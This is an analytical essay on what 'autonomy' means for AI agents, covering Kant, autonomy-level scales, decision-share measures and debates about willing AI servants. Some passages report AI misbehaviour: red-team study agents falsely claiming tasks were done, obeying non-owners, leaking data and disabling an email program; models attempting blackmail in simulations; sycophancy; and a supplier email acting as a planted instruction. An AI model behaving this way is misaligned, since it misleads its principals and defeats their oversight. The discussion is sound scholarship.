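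Luck and d'Inverno's account of where autonomy comes from is less secure. One agent may adopt a goal from another, which adopted it from a third, but the chain has to start somewhere. They start it with agents that generate goals from motivations, which are basic desires or preferences that do not derive from anything else. Greed, for example, may produce the goal of robbing a bank. But they also suggest that designers can guide an autonomous agent by giving it suitable motivations. An agent could then generate all its own goals and still do exactly what its designer intended, which is not what most people mean by freedom of will.

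They also question whether engineers should want strong autonomy. Many tasks do not need it, and it could be very dangerous in systems that control tanks or missiles.

### Should we say "independent" instead of "autonomous"?

The most demanding meaning of autonomy comes from Immanuel Kant. The word combines the Greek for "self" and "law", and for Kant an autonomous will gives itself the law it follows. That law must be one that could hold for everyone. If a shopkeeper gives correct change only because cheating would drive customers away, his desire for profit supplies the rule, and he would have no reason to follow it if cheating were profitable. If he gives correct change because he could not want everyone to cheat, he has imposed the rule on himself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), Kant's law has to be universal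 because it can take no content from desires or from anyone's particular situation. Autonomy in this sense has little to do with supervision, and a prisoner under constant watch can have it.

The University of Cape Town's *Self-Driving Cars & Care Bots* (2025), an essay from its Ethics Lab, starts from Kant's definition and argues that we should call machines independent and not autonomous. It has three premises:

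1. Autonomy requires self-legislation, moral responsibility and genuine free will.
2. Humans have these because they can reflect, create ethical principles and answer for their actions.
3. Robots and AI lack them because programming and external inputs determine what they do.

The essay concludes that we should call robots and AI "independently functional" rather than autonomous. Its example is a care robot that reminds nursing home residents to take their medicine. The robot works without a nurse beside it, but it cannot judge whether giving the reminder is morally right.

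Premise 1 is true of Kant's autonomy but not of every other kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes moral autonomy from personal autonomy, which can apply to any area of life. Someone who becomes a dancer because she loves dancing chooses autonomously in the personal sense, although she lays down no law for anyone else. The entry also cites Joel Feinberg's view that "autonomy" has at least four meanings in moral and political philosophy alone. Engineers have added others, such as calling an agent autonomous because it runs without a user, which doesn't imply that it has free will. The essay's practical worry is that people will think it does and stop holding humans responsible for what machines do. This could well happen, but it depends on how people understand the word, which we can't learn from Kant's definition.

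The argument does not need premise 2, that all humans can reflect on principles, because the claim about machines follows from the other two premises. Premise 2 is also false, since a newborn baby cannot do this. But it is still useful for deciding what to look for in a machine. The ability to reflect is a better sign of independence than accountability is, because courts already hold companies accountable without asking whether they can reflect.

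Premise 3 may be right that current machines lack self-legislation, but its reasoning is weak. If a system lacks free will whenever prior causes and outside influences determine what it does, people may lack it too. The premise also suggests that programmers write a rule for each response, but nobody writes the rule by which a language model picks a supplier. A better reason would be that the system cannot examine its goal and reject it on principle. That is harder to establish for a language model than for a simple care robot, because the model can output moral objections to a task. Whether it reflects on anything when it does so is part of the dispute about acting for reasons. Even according to the essay, a conscious machine able to revise its own ethics would reopen the question.

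Even if we accept all three premises, they show only that machines are not autonomous in Kant's sense. They do not support the other half of the conclusion, that machines are independent. The essay defines independence as freedom from external control, but according to premise 3, programming and external inputs determine everything a machine does. Machines are therefore not independent by the essay's own definition. The essay could avoid this problem by using "independent" to mean only that a machine works without human intervention, but "unsupervised" would be clearer.

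Another objection is that "independent" has as many senses as the word it is supposed to replace. Dictionary.com gives "autonomous" and "free" as equivalents for one sense of *independent*, and Merriam-Webster gives "self-governing". Calling a weapon independent could just as easily lead someone to conclude that no human is responsible for what it does.

Engineers with similar doubts about "autonomous" chose a different replacement. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), a standard for describing automated driving, avoids the word for two main reasons. The word obscures whether a vehicle relies on communication with outside entities, in which case SAE International would call the system cooperative. It also suggests self-government, while even the most advanced driving systems run on algorithms and obey their users. The standard instead uses the term "driving automation", which means only that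 a machine does some or all of the driving. This term is better than "independent" because it implies nothing about who controls the machine or what the machine needs.

One advantage of the word "independent" is that it naturally takes "of". If someone calls an agent independent, a listener can ask "of whom?", whereas "autonomous" sounds complete on its own.

### A dead programmer and a silent spacecraft

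Suppose a programmer writes a program that posts the local weather online every hour. She pays for ten years of hosting and dies a month later. The program keeps running. She can no longer supervise or stop it, so in those respects it is independent of her. But it still pursues the goal she gave it, as an executor carries out the wishes of someone who has died.

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) defines an agent as autonomous when no principal retains authority over it, even if an owner originally set its goals. By that definition, a program could become autonomous the moment its programmer dies, without any change to its code. Autonomy in this sense depends on the program's relation to people, which can change while the program stays the same, just as a man becomes a widower when his wife dies, even if he is asleep at the time. The change in the relation is real, but "autonomous"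 is a misleading word for it, because the program is no better able to direct itself than before.

Whether anyone else has authority over the program depends on what happens to the programmer's property. If her heirs inherit the right to change its instructions, they become its principals. If a thief has the password and the heirs don't, the heirs still have authority over the program, but the thief has power over it. The hosting company can still switch it off. If the employee who set up the purchasing agent died, authority over that agent would not change, because its principal is the firm.

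A spacecraft might pass behind a planet and lose radio contact for forty minutes. During that time, its software can change course to avoid debris, and nobody on Earth can approve or prevent the manoeuvre. The spacecraft is then both unsupervised and beyond its controllers' power. The purchasing agent is also unsupervised at night, but an employee who wakes up can still stop it. Once contact returns, the controllers can give the spacecraft new instructions, so it steers independently of them for those forty minutes but is not independent over the mission as a whole.

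However, radio contact is only a rough guide to how much power controllers have over a spacecraft. Controllers who expect to lose contact when it passes behind a planet can send commands in advance that take effect while it is there. Conversely, a radio signal takes minutes to reach Mars, so controllers in full contact with a spacecraft there cannot stop a manoeuvre that lasts thirty seconds.

If a spacecraft's radio fails permanently, it is unsupervised and nobody can stop it. As long as its solar panels and computer work, it may not need anyone's help either. It would then be more independent than almost any person. But if its software can only point an antenna at Earth and wait, it has almost no freedom of action.

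## Working without supervision

When engineers and companies call an agent autonomous, they usually mean that it works without supervision. Buyers care about this kind of independence because they want to know how much of their staff's time an agent will take up. It is harder to measure than it looks. Researchers have proposed several scales, and the same agent can come near the top of one and near the bottom of another.

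### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* ranks agents on five levels by what they leave for the user to do. Its main example is an agent that helps with a report on how generative AI has affected the US economy. The model, tools and request stay the same at every level, and only the user's role changes.

| Level | User's role | Who plans the work | What the user does |
|---|---|---|---|
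| 1 | Operator | The user | Does most of the work and calls on the agent for searches, summaries or code |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both | Edits the plan, divides up the tasks and can take over the agent's share |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent, with the user's advice | Comments, asks for changes and can pause the agent |
| 4 | Approver | The agent | Supplies passwords and agrees to consequential steps |
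| 5 | Observer | The agent | Reads the logs and can switch the agent off |

The purchasing agent fits level 4, since it needs nobody for orders up to $500 and needs approval above that. It does not reach level 5, because the firm can give it new instructions and a level 5 agent accepts none once it has started. The second agent from the first section, which holds every order until a manager approves it in the morning, also seems to fit level 4, because the manager does nothing except approve. Yet the paper says elsewhere that an agent has a low level of autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. The levels describe what the user does but not how often, and these two agents differ mostly in how often they need approval.

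The paper's main claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. Even a weak agent can run alone on a simple task. The paper therefore distinguishes autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, using "intention" loosely enough to cover software. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it runs all day without anyone checking its results. An agent with many tools that keeps asking its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

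This separation is useful because it gives the firm two ways to limit its purchasing agent. If the firm worries about embarrassing emails to suppliers, it should probably take away the agent's email, which would reduce what the agent can do. An approval step is probably better for a firm that worries about overspending, because it would give someone else a say in what the agent does.

The paper proposes finding an agent's level by first running it on a set of tasks with no help. If it succeeds often enough, it counts as level 5. If not, the testers let a user approve steps, then give advice, and so on until it succeeds. This procedure measures how much help the agent needs, not how much control its design gives the user. For example, the table puts a report-writing agent at level 2 if its user can edit the plan and take over at any time. But a good agent of this kind might pass the test with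 no help, which would put it at level 5.

### Levels by range of tasks

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, similarly define autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control, but their six levels also depend on how many tasks the agent can do this way. An agent at A.0 can act only as its principal dictates. At A.1 it can do a single task automatically, and at A.2 a range of tasks, with the principal ready to take control at any time. At A.3 it does most tasks independently but relies on the principal for critical decisions. At A.4 it does all tasks independently in certain circumstances, and at A.5 it does all tasks without oversight.

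The calculator agent would rank near the top of the first scale because its user has nothing to do. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale it seems to belong at A.1 because it does only one thing. Both rankings are valid, since the first scale helps a user judge how much attention the agent will need, and the second helps an employer judge how much of a job it could take over.

A further difficulty with the second scale is that an agent's level depends on what counts as its tasks. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted the scale from SAE International's levels of driving automation. Driving involves a fairly fixed list of tasks, such as steering and braking, so it is clear what "all tasks" means, but office work has no such list. If the purchasing agent's tasks are to compare prices and place orders of up to $500, it does all of them alone in those circumstances and reaches A.4. If its tasks include everything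 a purchasing department does, such as negotiating contracts and inspecting deliveries, it may be no higher than A.1. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also treat generality as a separate dimension of agents, so a narrow agent may be rated lower on both dimensions for the same narrowness.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think A.5, the highest level of autonomy on their scale, is undesirable because the principal loses control, unless developers limit the system's capabilities, contain its effects and align it robustly. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* likewise says that the risks of an agent at its highest level, level 5, may outweigh the benefits in most cases.

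### Two dimensions instead of one

In 2013, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues argued in *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* that no single scale of autonomy could work. They divide autonomy into self-directedness, which is freedom from outside control, and self-sufficiency, which is a machine's ability to take care of itself. By self-sufficiency they mean something close to competence at the task, which is less demanding than needing no resources or help from anyone, so the purchasing agent can be self-sufficient while spending the firm's money.

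A machine can have the ability to act by itself without the freedom to do so, or the freedom without the ability. NASA's early Mars rovers could do more by themselves than NASA allowed. Failure would have been so expensive that a large team of engineers directed them closely, which Bradshaw and colleagues call under-reliance. The opposite error, over-trust, is letting a machine run freely in a situation it cannot handle. A machine with little ability or freedom burdens its operators, and one with a lot of both can still cause trouble if the people working with it cannot tell what it is doing or why.

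Bradshaw and colleagues also report that a task force of the US Defense Science Board had advised the Defense Department to stop debating levels of autonomy. It reasoned that a mission consists of many functions, some of them simultaneous, and that people and machines may share each one differently. No single level of autonomy describes the purchasing agent's work either, since in one night it might compare paper prices by itself, wait for approval of an $800 order, and follow an employee's instruction about which pens to buy.

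Supporters of levels could reply that a level can serve as a ceiling. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes that an outside body issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate with given tools in a given environment. An agent can have a ceiling even if it usually works well below it. But this reply doesn't address Bradshaw and colleagues' other point, that competence depends on the situation. A thermostat regulates the temperature of a living room well but would fail outdoors in Antarctica. Similarly, the purchasing agent may order paper very well but do badly when a supplier offers a substitute that jams the firm's printers. If it is free to order both at the same level, the firm trusts it too much with the substitute, even though its trust is appropriate for the paper.

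### A share in the decision

Another approach defines autonomy by who makes the decisions. *Autonomy of Decision-Makers in Coalitions*, by Barber and Martin, defines an agent's degree of autonomy separately for each goal, as the degree to which the process of deciding how to pursue that goal is free from intervention by any other agent, human or artificial.

Barber and Martin distinguish three kinds of intervention. Others can change the agent's surroundings, as when a supplier raises its price. They can influence its beliefs, as when a supplier emails that its paper is the best on the market. Or they can determine its tasks, as when a manager tells it to buy from a particular supplier. Barber and Martin treat freedom from the third kind as the main dimension of autonomy. In *Adaptive decision-making frameworks for dynamic multi-agent organizational change*, Martin and Barber (2006) explain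 that an agent keeps some control over the effect of information because it still has to interpret it, but has no such control over tasks it must accept from others.

Their model has three parts. D is the set of agents who decide, G is the set of goals they decide about, and C is the set of agents who must carry out the decisions. Luck and d'Inverno summarise an earlier version of the measure: an agent that decides alone has complete autonomy, one that shares the decision has less in proportion to the number of deciders, and one with no part in the decision has none. In slides that accompany the work, Barber, Martin and Graser (2002) place these cases on a line from 0 to 1. If all the deciders have an equal say, we can write the measure for agent a as

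A(a) = 1/|D| if a is in D, and 0 otherwise

where |D| is the number of deciders. For the purchasing agent, this gives the following results.

| What the agent has to buy | Who decides how (D) | Agent's share |
|---|---|---|
| Paper for $200, from any supplier | The agent | 1 |
| A desk for $800, if a manager agrees | The agent and the manager | 1/2 |
| The same desk, if the finance director must agree too | The agent, the manager and the director | 1/3 |
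| Pens that an employee has chosen, from a supplier the employee has named | The employee | 0 |

It is tempting to combine these shares into one figure. Suppose that in a month the agent places twenty-seven orders of $100 by itself and three of $900 with a manager's agreement. If every order counts equally, its average share is

(27 × 1 + 3 × 1/2) / 30 = 0.95

But the small orders come to $2,700 and so do the large ones. If every dollar counts equally, the average is

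(2,700 × 1 + 2,700 × 1/2) / 5,400 = 0.75

Neither average is more correct. Barber and Martin avoid the problem by keeping the goals separate. They think people disagree about whether a thermostat is autonomous because each side has a different goal in mind. The thermostat decides for itself how to keep a room at a set temperature, but not what that temperature should be.

The share of one half for the desk is imprecise because the formula treats a manager who can only say yes or no the same as one who compares desks with the agent, although they have different kinds of power. Martin and Barber mention a fuller version that allows unequal shares, but they leave veto power and sign-off requirements, now the most common forms of supervision for software agents, to future work.

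Language models raise a second problem. Barber and Martin's distinction between influencing beliefs and assigning tasks works well if these are separate kinds of message, but a language model receives both as text. If a supplier's email includes the sentence "Order from us tonight", the agent may treat this as information or follow it as an instruction. In the second case the supplier has in effect decided, and the agent's share for that order falls to 0 even though nobody at the firm has intervened.

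### Whom people see as the cause

Experiments suggest that people also consider who made the decision when they judge what an AI has caused. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado asked British and American volunteers, recruited online, to read a story in which an AI system steals money by hacking into bank accounts. The volunteers rated from 0 to 100 how much the user and the AI had each caused the losses, and how much each was to blame. In the first study, with fifty participants, the user had asked the AI only to make money, and the AI chose to hack the accounts. The average causal rating was 80 for the AI and 42 for the user.

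The second study, with about 160 participants, varied who had chosen what. Each participant read one of three versions.

| Version of the story | AI as cause | User as cause | Blame for AI | Blame for user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user chose the goal and the hacking | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| The user chose the goal and the AI chose the hacking | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| The AI chose both | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |

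The AI carries out the hacking in every version. When the user specified the hacking, participants saw the user as the main cause, even though the AI's action came closer to the loss. When the AI chose the means, they saw the AI as the main cause, and letting it choose the goal as well made no significant further difference to the causal ratings. Barber and Martin's measure has the same pattern. It concerns how an agent pursues a goal, regardless of where the goal came from, so the AI's share in deciding how to get the money is 0 in the first version and 1 in the other two.

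The match is suggestive, but the user also orders a crime in the first version and makes an innocent request in the second. Participants may have judged the user less harshly in the second version because the user had done nothing wrong, whatever they thought about the AI's autonomy. This would less easily explain why the AI's causal rating rose from 62 to 80. A version in which the user asks for something harmless, specifies how to do it, and gets a bad result would help separate the two explanations.

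In a third study, the AI gave the instruction and a human did the hacking. Participants consistently rated the human as more of a cause than an AI that had done the same thing. Their judgements therefore depended on whether the actor was a human or an AI, as well as on how much it decided. In a further experiment, mentioning the AI's developer lowered the ratings of the user but not of the AI. These results don't establish what caused the loss, but they suggest that people may blame an agent for what goes wrong if a company advertises it as choosing its own methods.

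### Agents that do not know when to ask

An agent that works alone sometimes needs to recognise that it should stop and ask someone. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, studied agents that could work alone but could not reliably recognise when to ask. The six agents ran on separate virtual machines, using the open-source framework OpenClaw and two recent language models. They had email accounts, long-term memory and unrestricted command-line access, and could edit their own operating instructions. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers gave them ordinary requests and also tried to trick them.

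The study describes eleven cases where something went wrong. Some agents obeyed people who were not their owners or revealed sensitive information to them. Others reported that they had finished a task when they had not. One agent had to keep a secret in an email. It had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its whole email program without properly checking that the information was gone. A human assistant in that position would probably have asked the owner what to do.

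Shapira and colleagues rate these agents L2 on a scale from L0 to L5 developed by co-author Reuth Mirsky. An agent at L2 can carry out well-defined parts of a task alone. An agent at L3 can also recognise when a situation is beyond its competence and hand control to a human before things go wrong. Their agents do not reach L3 because getting stuck and waiting is not enough. Asking for help at the right moment raises an agent's level on this scale, whereas a scale based on the user's role ranks an agent lower the more it consults its user.

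The agents were also less independent in practice than their set-up allowed. OpenClaw started each agent every thirty minutes to see whether anything needed attention, so an agent could have given itself a list of steps and worked through it. The agents rarely did so. They usually asked their owners for detailed instructions, even when an owner had told them to act autonomously. Yet they often continued when they should have asked for help. Software faults explain part of this, since scheduled tasks often failed to start, but the pattern remained after the researchers fixed the set-up.

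We can't tell from the study how common such failures are, because the researchers were looking for weaknesses and a single success was enough to demonstrate one. The agents avoided some of the traps and sometimes referred suspicious emails to their owners without being told to. But the study does show that an agent can have the tools and permission to work alone without a reliable sense of when it shouldn't.

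### When nobody is watching

All these scales share a difficulty, because whether an agent is supervised depends partly on what people do. If the manager who approves the orders goes on holiday and a colleague clicks "approve" without reading them, the agent becomes unsupervised without itself changing.

This affects even the simplest measure, which is how long an agent runs before somebody steps in. Suppose a manager checks a fraction c of the orders, chosen at random, and rejects a fraction r of those. On average, the number of orders from one rejection to the next is

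1 / (c × r)

If a manager checks all of an agent's orders and rejects one in fifty, the agent will go about 50 orders between rejections. If the manager checks only one order in ten by the same standard, it will go about 500. The agent seems ten times as independent, but it makes just as many bad choices as before. If the manager stops checking, the agent will run without intervention indefinitely. So a long run without intervention may mean that the agent is good, that its task is easy or that nobody checked. To tell these apart, we need to know how often someone checked as well as how often someone intervened.

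One way to avoid this problem is to ignore what supervisors do and look only at the design. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* does this by defining autonomy as the extent to which developers intend the agent to run without its user. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Stein, Cihon and colleagues go further and score the code that runs an agent on the agent's possible impact and the oversight it is under. An inspector can tell from the code whether an order has to wait for approval, but not whether the manager reads the order before approving it, which is usually what the firm's auditors would want to know.

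Looking at the design also doesn't solve the problem of the simple script. The weather program from the last section posts the temperature every hour, and its author meant it to run without her. Judged by its user's role, it would score near the top, but it needs no supervision only because it has nothing to decide. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* would not count it as autonomous, because the decisions are made elsewhere. Barber and Martin's measure gives no clear answer. Only the program is involved while it runs, but we could say either that it decides everything alone or that its author decided everything in advance, depending on what we count as a decision.

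A capable agent may still have to ask for approval. Suppose one agent can earn money by itself and a second can do so only if its user clicks a button. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* points out that the two carry similar risks, but a safety test that looks only for success without help would pass the second as harmless. The second agent would score low because it needs that click, so its score is a poor measure of what it can do.

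In his work on self-driving cars, the philosopher Sven Nyholm describes what he calls supervised and deferential agency. A system with this kind of agency pursues goals in a limited area, following rules and responding to its surroundings, while someone with authority over it can stop it or take control. Nyholm argues that the people who supervise or manage the system should be held responsible for what it does. He still considers this a real, though limited, form of agency, which the system exercises in collaboration with people. Similarly, a trainee surgeon is still the one operating when a consultant watches and could step in.

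This describes a capable agent that asks for approval better than a low score on an autonomy scale does. It treats the user's power to intervene as part of what kind of agent the system is, rather than as something that makes the system less of an agent. This description also explains why the script seems out of place at the top of a scale, since the script hardly qualifies as an agent even before we consider supervision.

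An agent can be supervised without being deferential. When the purchasing agent tries to place an $800 order, it is supervised but not deferring, because the order has to wait for a manager whatever the model outputs. It would be deferring if it found a $300 order with a suspiciously low price and emailed the manager before buying, even though it had permission to go ahead. That email would raise its score on Mirsky's scale but lower it on a scale based on how little the agent involves its user.

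## Whose goals the agent pursues

An agent can work without asking anyone for instructions and still be pursuing someone else's goal, as portrait painters often do. The client chooses the sitter, and the painter decides on the pose, the light and the colours. In Castelfranchi's terms, the painter has executive autonomy over the portrait. She also has motivational autonomy if she took the commission to pay for a studio she wants. *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls executive autonomy weak and motivational autonomy strong, and says a strongly autonomous agent can revise its goals and values.

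The purchasing agent clearly has some executive autonomy, since it picks the supplier. Whether it has any of the other kind of autonomy may depend on how it got its goals.

### How an agent comes by a goal

Castelfranchi (2011), in *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society*, distinguishes four origins. Some goals are built in. Evolution gave people the goal of staying warm, and an engineer can give a robot a fixed set of motives. Others come from learning, as when a child who practises the piano for sweets ends up wanting to play for its own sake. Planning produces a third kind, so that someone who wants to be in Rome on Friday acquires the goal of buying a ticket. Finally, an agent can adopt a goal from somebody else. In simplified notation, X adopts the goal p from Y when

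Goal(X, p) because Bel(X, Goal(Y, p))

Agent X has a goal because it believes that Y has it, and drops the goal on learning that Y no longer does. For example, a waiter bringing soup to a table stops when the customer cancels the order.

Adoption also needs a motive. The waiter may want to be kind or to earn a wage, or may share the customer's aim. Castelfranchi therefore groups goals that someone writes into an agent with no real choice about them with built-in goals rather than adopted ones.

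Suppose that one night the purchasing agent emails a supplier to ask whether twenty boxes of paper can arrive by Thursday. If we keep asking what each step is for, we get a short chain:

1. It sends the email to find out when the paper can arrive.
2. It finds this out in order to choose a supplier.
3. It chooses a supplier in order to buy paper.
4. It buys paper in order to keep the firm supplied.

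The agent's own planning produced everything except the last goal, which the firm wrote into its instructions. The agent has no representation of why it should keep the firm supplied. The firm wants paper because its staff need it to do the work that customers pay for. Keeping the firm supplied is therefore an end for the agent but a means for the firm. Castelfranchi (2022), in *Purposiveness of Human Behavior*, distinguishes goals, which an agent represents, from functions of its behaviour, which it doesn't. In this sense, the firm's profit is a function of the agent's orders, much as pollination is a function of a bee's visits to flowers.

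One could add a fifth step, that the agent keeps the firm supplied in order to follow its instructions, as the developer trained the model to do. It would then have adopted the firm's goal out of a built-in motive to obey. If the firm told the agent to stop buying and tidy the supplier list instead, it would probably switch at once, which supports this reading, since an agent that wanted supplies for their own sake would have some reason to carry on buying. But the switch is equally consistent with having no motive, just as a vending machine delivers crisps on request without adopting anyone's wish for them. Either way, the chain ends in something that the firm wrote or the developer trained.

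### Somebody has to start

Luck and d'Inverno's claim that a chain of adopted goals has to start somewhere came up earlier. We can set out the argument behind it like this:

1. Every agent pursues a goal.
2. It has either adopted that goal from another agent or generated it.
3. A chain of adoptions cannot go back for ever, because a goal has to exist before anyone can pass it on.

It follows that at least one agent in every chain generated its goal, but the others may have adopted theirs. In the purchasing agent's case, the people who run the firm could have generated the goal, so the argument doesn't show that the purchasing agent did.

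The third premise also assumes that adopters are right about what others want. Suppose a couple go to the opera because each wrongly believes that the other would love to. Both have adopted a goal by Castelfranchi's definition, but neither had it to begin with. Two software agents could end up in a similar loop if each treated the other's messages as requests. Luck and d'Inverno surely did not mean to count a mistake as generating a goal, though we might say that the first mistake did.

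Luck and d'Inverno call motivations, such as greed, non-derivative. This can mean that an agent doesn't pursue a desire for the sake of anything further, or that it didn't get the desire from anyone. Suppose engineers build a greedy trading program. Its desire for money is non-derivative only in the first sense, because it wants money for its own sake but got that desire from the engineers. Luck and d'Inverno accept this, since they let designers choose an agent's motivations. Motivations therefore end the regress of adoption, but we can still ask whether the resulting goals are the agent's or its designers'.

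### The argument from design

Many people think that this question has an easy answer:

1. A designed agent's goals come from its designers.
2. Goals that come from someone else are not one's own.
3. Therefore, a designed agent has no goals of its own.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but both premises are doubtful.

Against the first, *How to Count AIs* (2026) cites behaviour that nobody asked for. One version of ChatGPT learned that positive responses to users earned rewards, and became so sycophantic that it encouraged some users' dangerous ideas. In simulations where a model's goals conflicted, some leading models attempted blackmail. The paper concludes that AI agents already promote goals of their own. These cases are evidence against the claim that designers choose every goal, but they don't show that the unchosen goals belong to the agent. If a misprint in the firm's instructions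 turned "pens" into "pans", the purchasing agent might spend the night looking for pans. Nobody would have intended that goal, but it still wouldn't be the agent's own.

The second premise would rule out too much, because people get many of their values from their parents, who often shape a child's goals deliberately. If a father brings up his daughter to love the violin, and at thirty she practises four hours a day, playing well is her goal, even though he gave it to her. The test of retained authority in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* gives no weight to where a goal came from. Anyone who wants to keep the second premise has to find a difference between the violinist and a designed agent.

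### Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore

Formosa and colleagues make the fullest attempt to state the difference, separating basic, autonomous and moral agency. Basic agency is the flexible pursuit of a goal in response to one's surroundings. They say a bacterium has it because it keeps adjusting what it does to survive. In their view, current AI lacks basic agency and only appears to pursue goals, because it is designed to work within "pre-programmed objectives" and optimise outcomes that others have specified.

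Autonomous agency also requires authentic values, meaning values that don't result from manipulation, oppression or undue influence. The agent must be competent to govern itself, which takes skills such as critical reflection and attitudes such as self-respect. Formosa and colleagues derive three requirements. An autonomous agent sets its own goals and decides which matter most. It chooses from an adequate range of worthwhile options, unlike a man stuck in a pit who can only decide whether to drink his last drop of water now or later. And it can examine and change its values.

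They think current AI fails all three. They compare it to a person who grew up under severe oppression, because training and feedback impose its values and it cannot criticise them. A language model can output "I respect myself", but they deny that it could have the self-understanding that self-respect requires. They allow that a future system that weighed competing moral principles across many unfamiliar cases might be a moral agent in a limited sense, even without consciousness. They suggest that other agents might owe such a system nothing, because having interests that matter morally probably requires consciousness.

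The argument is weakest where it denies basic agency. A bacterium didn't choose survival as its goal and cannot give it up, so its objective is at least as rigid as a program's. If the bacterium is an agent and the program isn't, the reason must be something else, such as that the bacterium's own existence is at stake. "Pre-programmed" is also a poor description of the purchasing agent. Its goal is a sentence in ordinary English that the firm could replace at any time, and the agent changes its plan when a supplier runs out of stock. This doesn't make the goal the agent's own, since a goal that somebody else can easily replace is no more its own than one fixed in code.

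The comparison with oppression is better, but it supports a weaker conclusion. A woman whose community taught her that her place is in the kitchen may badly want to cook well. We might say her autonomy is impaired, but hardly that she has no goals. The cases also differ because we can ask what she would have wanted if she had grown up elsewhere, whereas a model has no values before training for anyone to suppress.

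### What makes a goal one's own

Formosa and colleagues rely on several differences at once, so it helps to test them one at a time.

Reflection does not seem necessary for a goal to be one's own. A four-year-old who wants to press the lift button herself has never examined that desire, but it is certainly hers. Reflection probably makes people more autonomous, though they have their own goals long before they can reflect on them.

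The power to revise a goal looks like a more promising test of whose goal it is, though it has exceptions. In *The ethics of robot servitude*, Petersen (2007) points out that Gandhi could reason his way out of eating and that priests can reason their way out of sex. But most people have some desires they could never give up, which the philosopher Alfred Mele calls "unsheddable". A mother may be unable to stop wanting her child to be safe, but that goal is still hers.

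It matters more who else can revise the goal. The firm can change the purchasing agent's goal by typing a sentence, but the violinist's father cannot change hers that way. Being able to edit its own instructions, as the OpenClaw agents in the last section could, would not by itself give an agent goals of its own, because it might make the edits only when someone asked it to.

Endorsement means wanting to have the desire one has. Harry Frankfurt made it central to autonomy, and it explains why a smoker who hates his craving may feel that it isn't really his. But a designer could build in the endorsement along with the desire. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine such a case in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020). Sun Probe is a conscious spacecraft built to plunge into the Sun and send back data, and it knows this and is delighted. Anyone who doubts that the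 desire is Sun Probe's own because engineers installed it should have the same doubt about the delight.

Schwitzgebel and Garza contrast it with Second Probe, which grows up among robot parents, goes to a robot school, tries out other values and eventually chooses the same mission. At launch the two may be identical except for their memories. Schwitzgebel and Garza think Second Probe makes its choice more autonomously, which seems right. Engineers may have designed Second Probe too, so the difference is that it had a chance to become something else before it chose the mission.

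The remaining question is whether the designer's intention makes an agent's goals the designer's. Pruss (2026) argues that anyone who designs a digital person decides its basic purposes and thereby controls it, even if the purpose is that it should live its own free life. Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, disagrees, and doubts that his own autonomy would suffer if he learned that a god had designed him. Bales has the better case on the narrow question of whose goals they are, because exactly the same digital person, produced by a freak accident, would pursue the same things just as firmly. The designer can still be guilty of something because of the intention, but that doesn't make the goals the designer's.

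None of the four tests supports the second premise, so a designed agent could in principle have goals of its own, but the purchasing agent does not. The firm set its goal, and the agent has not made that goal its own in the way the violinist made her father's goal hers. If the firm deleted the sentence stating the goal, nothing would lead the agent to return to buying paper.

### Willing servants

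An agent might have the goal of serving, and that goal might be hard for anyone to delete. Philosophers have argued about whether it would be right to create such an agent. They usually assume that it would have a roughly human-like mind and moral status, meaning that it would matter morally for its own sake.

Petersen thinks it would be permissible to build robots that want to serve people. He imagines a robot that finds the look and smell of clean laundry as rewarding as people find an orgasm, and that arrives at your house hoping to do the washing. He argues that this is not slavery, because slaves work against their will. He also offers followers of Kant a dilemma. If the robot is capable of autonomy, doing laundry is one of its own ends, and we would wrong it by interfering. If it isn't, using it wrongs it no more than using a washing machine wrongs the machine. Petersen adds that nobody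 could own such a robot, and that it would be free to leave if it reasoned its way out of loving laundry.

The usual objection is that the same reasoning would let genetic engineers create humans who love laundry. Petersen also finds that repugnant, but he thinks it is surprisingly hard to say why. The engineers would not be depriving anyone of a better life, because each person they created would otherwise never have existed.

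The first half of Petersen's dilemma needs more argument, because an agent can be capable of autonomy and still have a desire that undermines it. Schwitzgebel and Garza describe a robot butler, Robo-Jeeves, that wants whatever its owner, Wooster, wants. If Wooster irrationally prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea, Jeeves's preferences must be circular too. If Wooster dies, Jeeves will need almost entirely new desires, whereas Wooster could lose Jeeves and live much as before. Schwitzgebel and Garza propose that any AI that deserves the same moral consideration as a human should have a proper sense of its own worth, and should get time to explore other values and perhaps adopt them.

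Schwitzgebel (2025) applies this to AI safety in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*. If a system is safe only when people can rely on it never to act against human interests, no self-respecting person is safe, because such a person would resist sufficiently bad treatment. Petersen has compared AI servants to a man who is content to wash dishes for a living. Schwitzgebel answers that the dishwasher took the job because it suits him and, unlike a perfectly devoted servant, doesn't regard his own interests as secondary.

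Bartek Chomanski instead faults the designers. He grants that willing servants might be autonomous on some accounts, and that creating them might do more good than harm. But as Schwitzgebel summarises the objection, people who set out to fix another person's choices in advance show the vice of manipulativeness. A critic of Petersen can therefore drop the claim that the servants lack autonomy and still object to making them.

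Bales defends that claim even for servants who are happy, may leave whenever they like, and never have to do anything immoral. He thinks their autonomy is impaired because all their desires are derivative. They want to vacuum because a human wants a clean room, and to cook because a human wants to eat. They also exist only because someone wanted a servant. Bales does not object to outside causes as such, since everyone's desires have them.

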